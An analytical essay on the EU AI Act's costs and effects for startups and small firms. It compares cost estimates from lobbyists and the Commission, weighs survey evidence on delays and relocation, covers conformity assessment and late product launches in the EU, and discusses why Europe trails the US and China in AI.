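Two sets of compliance cost figures for small firms circulate widely. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, put the cost at €300,000 to €400,000 upfront and €29,277 a year for each system. They attribute these figures to the EU's impact assessment, but the numbers match those in the study supporting the assessment.

The €400,000 corresponds to €401,450, the study's highest first-year cost for a company of 100 people with no quality system. Mueller had already applied the figure to businesses with up to 50 people, for which the study's maximum is €319,000. CEPS suggested that he had added two of its figures together, but the total appears in the study. The €29,277 is the yearly cost of the five requirements and excludes the €71,400 a year for maintaining the quality system. Helzer and Torres therefore give a starting cost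 that is too high for a small firm and a yearly cost that is too low.

Bonefeld-Dahl puts the initial cost for a firm of 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. The lower initial figure is the study's €319,000, rounded. For the higher one she cites *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), written for the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband). It draws on interviews with 23 organisations developing AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, which are not typical small firms. Her footnote lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. These add up to €600,000, but if the first item recurs every year, her later costs should be at least €300,000 a year, not €150,000. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about the same interviews, gives about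 €200,000 a year as a starting point for SMEs.

She gives no source for the €150,000, but the figure isn't absurd. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the supporting study's wage of €32 an hour didn't reflect the high salaries of AI developers and compliance staff. At twice that wage, the study's estimate for maintaining the quality system would rise from €71,400 to about €134,000 a year.

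Suppose a firm with 50 employees sells one high-risk product for five years. The table compares the two lobby estimates of its compliance costs with the official ones. The lobby estimates include recurring costs from the second year. The rows for the supporting study add the cost of the quality system to the €29,277 a year for the five requirements.

| Basis | First year | Each later year | Five years |
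|---|---|---|---|
| Helzer and Torres | €300,000–400,000 | €29,277 | €0.42–0.52 million |
| Bonefeld-Dahl | €320,000–600,000 | Up to €150,000 | Up to €0.92–1.2 million |
| Renda and colleagues, no quality system yet | €245,000–348,000 | €101,000 | €0.65–0.75 million |
| Renda and colleagues, quality system and compliance staff already in place | €126,000–169,000 | €38,000 | €0.28–0.32 million |
| European Commission | €6,000–14,500 | Audit fees, if any | €6,000–14,500 plus any audit fees |
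| Product not high-risk | None | None | None |

An existing quality system cuts the cost by more than half, but only if the firm already employs someone to run it. Renda and colleagues include that person's salary of €62,400 a year in both of their estimates, though they concede that a company with a quality system would already be paying it. With the salary included, the total would be €0.59 to €0.63 million, and the saving would be small.

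The outside check, which seems to have been Borggreen's main worry, accounts for little of the cost. If the firm without a quality system assessed its own product, it would avoid the external audits and reviews and save roughly €100,000 to €120,000 over five years, about 15 percent. Most of the cost is for procedures and staff it would need in any case. Saving time is therefore a stronger argument for CCIA's position on self-testing than saving money.

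If the product isn't high-risk, the firm pays none of this, though the lighter transparency rules may still apply. Staying outside the high-risk class can therefore save a small company several hundred thousand euros. This makes it easy to understand why Borggreen insists on a narrow definition. It also supports the civil-society groups' concern about self-exemption, since a firm that classifies its own product has a strong financial reason to decide it isn't high-risk.

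In the Center's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller says that €400,000 would take about 40 percent of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million. Bonefeld-Dahl repeats the percentage, which assumes a profit of about €1 million and applies to the first year. Later costs, which the supporting study estimates at about €101,000, would take 10 percent. But many startups make no profit and would have to pay with their investors' money.

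### What startups expected

In November 2022 several European AI associations asked companies what they expected from the Act. appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) drew on more than 100 AI startups and other companies, as well as 15 venture capital firms. The companies came from Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, according to Digital Poland's *Artificial Intelligence Act will reduce the competitiveness of the European AI ecosystem* (2022).

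According to the KI Bundesverband, one of the associations behind the survey, half of the 113 startups believed the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe. Sixteen percent, or about 18 companies, were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. Eleven of the 15 investors (73 percent) expected European AI startups to become less competitive. The law firm Burges Salmon adds that about half of the startups expected to pay €160,000 to €330,000, and 19 percent expected to pay more. That range closely matches the supporting study's figures, so the startups may have been partly repeating an estimate they had already seen.

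The survey comes closest to supporting Borggreen's claim about startups, but it is weak evidence. The associations represent AI companies and wanted changes to the law. Companies considering a move may not make one, and the 16 percent includes companies that might stop working on AI without relocating. The KI Bundesverband itself says that the data reflect "only a small fraction of the European Industry".

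The more important finding may be that 33 to 50 percent of the startups' systems would count as high-risk, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent. If that share held for all AI, the supporting study's estimate of €2.4 billion would rise to €8 to €12 billion. The share is probably too high for AI in general, because a sample of startups misses the many ordinary uses of AI in larger companies, and the self-exemption rule has since narrowed the high-risk category. Still, the survey is a good reason to doubt that the Commission's range held for startups.

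### Relief for small firms

Besides simpler documentation, the Act gives SMEs free and priority access to regulatory sandboxes and lower fees for outside assessment. It caps their fines at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, while the cap for large companies is the higher of the two. The smallest companies can run a simplified quality system. The Commission's Omnibus proposal, in the text circulated by the Council of the EU, added an EU-level sandbox from 2028.

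Many compliance costs still barely depend on a company's size. Under the supporting study's formula, a ten-person firm with no quality system would pay €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year, while a 100-person firm would pay €264,000 to €401,000. Per employee, the smaller firm would pay more than six times as much. It would also need a full-time compliance employee, a tenth of its workforce.

The Commission accepted that SMEs would find the costs harder to bear, but argued that most costs recur with each new product, so large companies save little by having many products. This is true of testing a dataset but not of the quality system, which is the largest expense. Renda and colleagues found that once a company has a quality system, certifying another product costs relatively little. The Commission also expected small firms to gain more than large ones from public trust in AI and from a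 single set of rules across the EU. That is plausible, especially for an unknown company selling to cautious hospitals or banks, but the Commission didn't estimate the benefit.

The KI Bundesverband objects that exemptions for SMEs don't help startups that plan to grow, because they would have to redo their compliance work after passing the size limit. The Omnibus raises that limit to 750 employees, which resolves much of the problem, since a startup that large can presumably afford a compliance department.

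Large companies pay more in total. Writing for ITIF in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the costs because they supply most of Europe's general-purpose models and many of its high-risk systems. Fines for breaking the law are separate from the cost of complying with it, but she also objects that they depend on worldwide turnover. Microsoft's AI business, for example, brings in less than 5 percent of the company's revenue, but a fine could reach 7 percent of its total revenue.

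Her argument is in tension with ITIF's earlier one. In 2021 Mueller warned that the Act would help foreign competitors take market share from European businesses. Both can be right if American companies pay more in total but are less affected by the expense. In that case the Act's fixed costs would hurt Europe's small firms most, as Borggreen feared. It would then be odd to describe the Act mainly as a burden on America.

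### Forecasts and real costs

All of these figures for the Act are forecasts, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. Companies have already spent money preparing, and providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but none of the estimates above measures that spending. Nagrath, writing in September 2026, gives no compliance cost for any American company.

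Bonefeld-Dahl gives an example from practice. Animals kept setting off a manufacturer's safety barriers at night and stopping its production lines, so it developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects. It abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements. She doesn't name the company or give the expected cost, so readers can't check whether the Act was decisive. Still, a survey of compliance spending would miss abandoned projects like this one. But regulators have good reason to check a camera that decides whether a machine may keep running near a person. Since the Omnibus, those checks have mainly fallen under machinery law.

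The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, offers a rough comparison. Renda and colleagues cite a 2013 forecast that the GDPR would cost the average SME about €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2019 survey cited by the Commission, 40 percent of SMEs had spent more than €10,000 in the first year, and 16 percent more than €50,000. First-year spending is usually higher than later spending, so the forecast and the survey aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason to be suspicious of the Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 for the AI Act.

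## Delayed launches, relocation and Europe's place behind the United States and China

Borggreen had good reason in 2020 to fear a long approval process. Inside Privacy's *European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* explains that a mandatory check before sale was a core element of the White Paper's plans, and some respondents wanted outsiders to carry it out. *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argued that "self-assessment cannot ensure that AI is trustworthy" and that independent testing centres should do most of the checking. CCIA asked for nearly the opposite, and got it for most high-risk systems.

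### Who checks a high-risk system

*Article 43*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's article on conformity assessment, specifies who does the assessment. An outside assessor is called a notified body because a national authority approves it and notifies the Commission.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Seven of the eight areas of listed uses, including hiring and education | The provider |
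| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A startup selling recruitment software can therefore assess its own product without waiting for outside approval. CCIA proposed almost exactly this kind of self-testing in June 2020. The Commission's 2021 draft already let providers assess most listed uses themselves, which may be one reason Borggreen's response to it was so mild.

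The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, though it would first have to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. A provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. Systems that keep learning after sale are exempt for changes the provider planned and documented at the start, but a startup that often rebuilds its product could have to repeat the work.

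A queue for assessment is more likely for regulated products. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body must now check the AI requirements too. The Omnibus, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), clarifies that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessment just because its product contains high-risk AI. But where product law lets manufacturers avoid a notified body by following standards, they can do so only if they also follow standards covering the AI Act's requirements, and many of those standards don't exist yet.

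Notified bodies for these products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act, six months before the duties for products begin. If many apply late, manufacturers could face the kind of delay Borggreen warned about.

The final text partly addresses CCIA's later worry about "deadlocks" at the Commission. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, is responsible for outside assessments of certain systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, so its own staff shouldn't hold them up, but companies still have to apply through the Commission.

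Before the assessment, companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions under a testing plan, either alone or with future customers. Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2027. Companies that use either option still need the assessment, but they can do useful work with customers while they prepare for it.

### Products that reached Europe late

The high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, so no launch has yet had to wait for a conformity assessment under the Act. Several well-known AI products reached the EU late because of other laws. Those delays are the closest available test of Borggreen's claim about delay, but only by analogy.

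| Product | Release elsewhere | EU release | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | About four months | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | About five months | Digital Markets Act |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | 14 September 2026 | Not available by 2 November 2026 | At least seven weeks | Digital Markets Act |

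Bard had been available in a number of countries since March, according to CPO Magazine's *Google Bard Is Greenlit in Europe After Addressing EU Privacy Concerns*. In mid-June the Irish data-protection authority, Google's main EU privacy regulator, said Google had recently announced a launch for that week. The authority's deputy commissioner said it had received no detailed briefing and no data-protection impact assessment, according to Silicon Republic. Google postponed the launch, and Bard arrived in the EU four weeks later.

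The regulator's objection therefore explains about one of the four months. Google may have spent the earlier months preparing for the GDPR, or may have put other markets first. The wait also brought some benefit. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) reports that Google made its use of data more transparent and let users opt out of certain uses.

Apple's cases concern the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. In June, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that its new assistant would not come to EU iPhones and iPads with that autumn's software. Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no date. Apple (2026) released the software on 14 September.

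Apple said it had designed a safe way to open the iPhone to rival assistants and would introduce it over 18 months. It said the Commission wanted those assistants to have direct access to users' data without essential protections. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption. In ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), he calls the decision Apple's alone and says the law doesn't stop the company from launching new products in Europe.

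As Regnier says, the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI. But if the law requires equal access and Apple isn't ready to provide it, releasing Siri AI would risk a fine, so the law probably did affect the decision. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls Apple's argument a pretext, because Apple could have released a version without some features and the assistant was probably unfinished anyway, with many languages missing. It expects an EU launch in spring 2027, a delay of six months or more, but that date is a guess.

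Apple's announcement also makes it unlikely that the AI Act was to blame. Apple promised EU users the same assistant on Macs, and the AI Act does not distinguish between laptops and phones. The Commission has, however, applied the DMA to the software of iPhones and iPads but not of Macs.

These delays make it more plausible that a slow check under the AI Act would hold products back. They also show that the delay would likely last months rather than years, as it did for Bard and the first version of Apple Intelligence. They are weak evidence about European startups, because Google and Apple are American companies that released products at home first, and the DMA's access duties don't apply to startups. General assistants also aren't normally high-risk, so products like these usually wouldn't need a conformity assessment even after 2027.

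### What small firms report

The best-known evidence on smaller companies is a survey published in October 2025 by the App Association, a trade group for app developers and other small technology firms. The polling company TechnoMetrica questioned owners and senior managers online in August and September. *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) covers 557 firms with up to 250 employees, and *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) covers 516 American firms.

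Among European firms that develop AI, 14 percent said regulations had significantly delayed their products, and another 45 percent said regulations had delayed them somewhat. In the American survey, 44 percent of AI developers reported delays. The European figures cover only about 280 firms, roughly half the sample, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

It is harder to say how much of the difference the AI Act caused, because the question was about regulations in general. Developers most often named compliance and approval processes as the source of delay (21 percent), followed by data privacy and security rules (18 percent) and regulatory uncertainty (16 percent). At the time, the Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models applied, but its high-risk duties did not. Some firms may have been preparing for those duties early, while others may have been describing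 the GDPR.

The sample also includes 123 British firms, to which the AI Act applies only if they do business in the EU. Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, described the whole sample as European without mentioning this. More than two in five American developers also blamed regulation, although the United States has no comparable federal AI law, so it would be wrong to attribute the full 59 percent to Europe's stricter approach.

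The survey's sponsor has an interest in the result. Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple provided more than half of the association's sponsorship revenue in 2020, which was about $9 million. This matters for another of the survey's findings, that 60 percent of European firms get AI tools later than firms elsewhere. One member the association quotes complains about waiting for Apple Intelligence. Apple therefore contributes to these delays when it withholds a product from the EU, while a group it funds attributes them to regulation.

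The App Association also estimates that delays cost the average European firm $109,000 to $375,000 a year. Most of this is savings that firms supposedly miss because they get AI tools 3 to 12 months late. The calculation multiplies yearly operating costs of $1.75 million by the share of firms that save money with AI (85 percent), the share facing delays (60 percent) and two further adjustments. It leaves out how much firms save, a median of 8.9 percent of costs in the survey, so the association in effect assumes that a firm using AI saves all its operating costs.

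Including that factor reduces the missed savings from $78,000–$313,000 to $7,000–$28,000. The estimate also counts $31,000–$62,000 in lost revenue, based on the association's assumption that firms losing clients lose 5 to 10 percent of their sales. The corrected total is about $38,000–$90,000. That is still a lot for a small company, but it is about a third of the published estimate at the low end and a quarter at the high end.

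Other answers in the survey don't fit the association's conclusion. Sixty-one percent of the European firms thought regulation would speed up the use of AI by creating clarity and trust, while 16 percent thought it would slow adoption. Fifty-nine percent expected additional rules to strengthen innovation, and 15 percent expected them to weaken it. Many firms evidently want regulation even though they find it slow. The sponsor opposes heavy advance regulation, so it had no obvious reason to produce this result.

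### Have startups left?

No one seems to have counted the startups that have left the EU because of the AI Act or launched abroad first to avoid it. The 2022 appliedAI survey covered only intentions. One App Association member, James Hansen of the British firm Layers Studio, predicts that "more and more successful startups will leave the EU", but the association's report contains no data on relocation.

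Startups may have left even though there is no count of them. A survey of firms in Europe leaves out founders who have already gone, and those who chose California before registering a company are hard to count. Even a good count wouldn't show whether the AI Act caused the moves, since startups also move to be near investors and customers. It would help to know, for example, whether makers of high-risk products left more often than other AI startups after 2021.

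The App Association's survey suggests that developers more often change their products than relocate, which is usually more expensive. Thirty-five percent said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules, most often in data handling and safety checks, while 60 percent said they had not. The survey doesn't describe any of these features, so customers might have lost useful tools or be better off without ones that collected too much of their data.

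### Why Europe is behind

Europe is behind the United States and China in building advanced AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. It put private AI investment that year at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Small technology firms in Europe also use AI less than American ones. In the App Association's surveys, which did not cover China, 50 percent of European firms and 62 percent of American firms actively used AI. Among those users, 32 percent in Europe and 45 percent in the United States had fully built it into their work.

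None of the Act's duties applied in 2024, so they could not have directly caused that year's gap, although companies may have reacted to the law in advance. The gap is also older than the proposal. In June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its draft, ITIF wrote that Europe was "already struggling in this race".

Borggreen's prediction is difficult to test. He warned that slow approvals could "keep Europe behind", and Europe is still behind, but most people would have expected that without the Act too. Europe could be behind whether the Act did serious damage, made no difference or even helped a little. A proper test would compare Europe with the Act to Europe without it. The nearest practical substitute would be to follow similar companies after December 2027, such as makers of recruitment software, which the Act treats as high-risk, and makers of stock-control software, which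 it generally doesn't.

The gap is older than the AI Act, but earlier regulation could still have contributed to it. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the App Association blames it along with the AI Act and the DMA. The association calls European and British regulation "a brake" and American regulation "a speed bump". Some people outside the technology lobby agree in part. Jones reports that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, wanted the AI Act paused until its risks were clearer, and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found European companies "too small and constrained by regulation" to benefit from new technologies.

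The first of the two explanations in the OECD's phrase may matter more. Training a large model takes enormous amounts of computing power, and a company must pay for it long before it has revenue. When the App Association asked European developers about their barriers, 47 percent named development costs and computing power, and 46 percent named intellectual property. Unclear or restrictive regulation came fourth at 38 percent, about the same as a shortage of talent, even though the survey's sponsor was campaigning against regulation. These answers are opinions and don't measure how much each barrier matters.

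European developers also depend heavily on foreign technology. Sixty-nine percent build on OpenAI's models, 59 percent on Microsoft's and 57 percent on Google's, while 28 percent use open-source or local models, which include Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. Relaxing the high-risk rules would make it easier to sell products built on these models, but it would do much less to produce a European rival, which first needs money and computing power.

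Europe's fragmented market is another common explanation, but that fragmentation is partly regulatory. A company selling across the EU deals with many languages and 27 national authorities. CCIA Europe's *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (2025) argues for mutual recognition between authorities because companies might otherwise have to adapt their products for each country. This argument supports better common rules as much as it supports fewer rules.

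The Commission cited market fragmentation as a reason to legislate. According to CMS's *High-risk AI*, the Commission argued in its White Paper that a common approach would prevent the market from splitting and speed up the use of trustworthy AI. In its impact assessment, it added that strict requirements would give citizens the confidence to embrace AI and encourage businesses to develop it.

The App Association's survey gives the trust argument some support beyond the 61 percent who expected rules to speed up adoption. Asked for their greatest concern about AI, 33 percent of firms chose data security and privacy, and only 9 percent chose regulation. Rules that made AI tools safer could remove a larger obstacle than they created. But American firms use AI more without a comparable law, so trust created by regulation can't be essential to adoption. The Commission's claim and Borggreen's both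 need the same evidence, which doesn't exist yet.

### The €3.4 trillion

CCIA Europe's claim that the EU stands to gain €3.4 trillion from AI by 2030 is also hard to verify. In its June 2025 consultation response, CCIA Europe attributes the figure to the Commission ("the Commission itself notes"), but it cites no document or study and doesn't say whether the sum is annual or a total over several years.

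The EU's economy produces about €18 trillion a year, so a yearly gain of €3.4 trillion would mean that AI adds nearly a fifth to it by 2030. If the gain is spread over several years, it is much less remarkable. Either way, the figure is an estimate of the benefit of AI, not the cost of the AI Act. CCIA would need to show how much of that benefit a delay in the rules would save, but it gives no estimate.

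The same response does give a source for a smaller figure, citing a *Financial Times* report that AI and the demand for data centres had added more than €150 billion to the market value of four of Europe's oldest industrial groups. CCIA uses this to argue that most of AI's economic value lies in transforming existing businesses. If that is right, Europe can gain a great deal from AI without leading the race Borggreen spoke of, and what matters most is how quickly its companies can adopt good AI products from any country.
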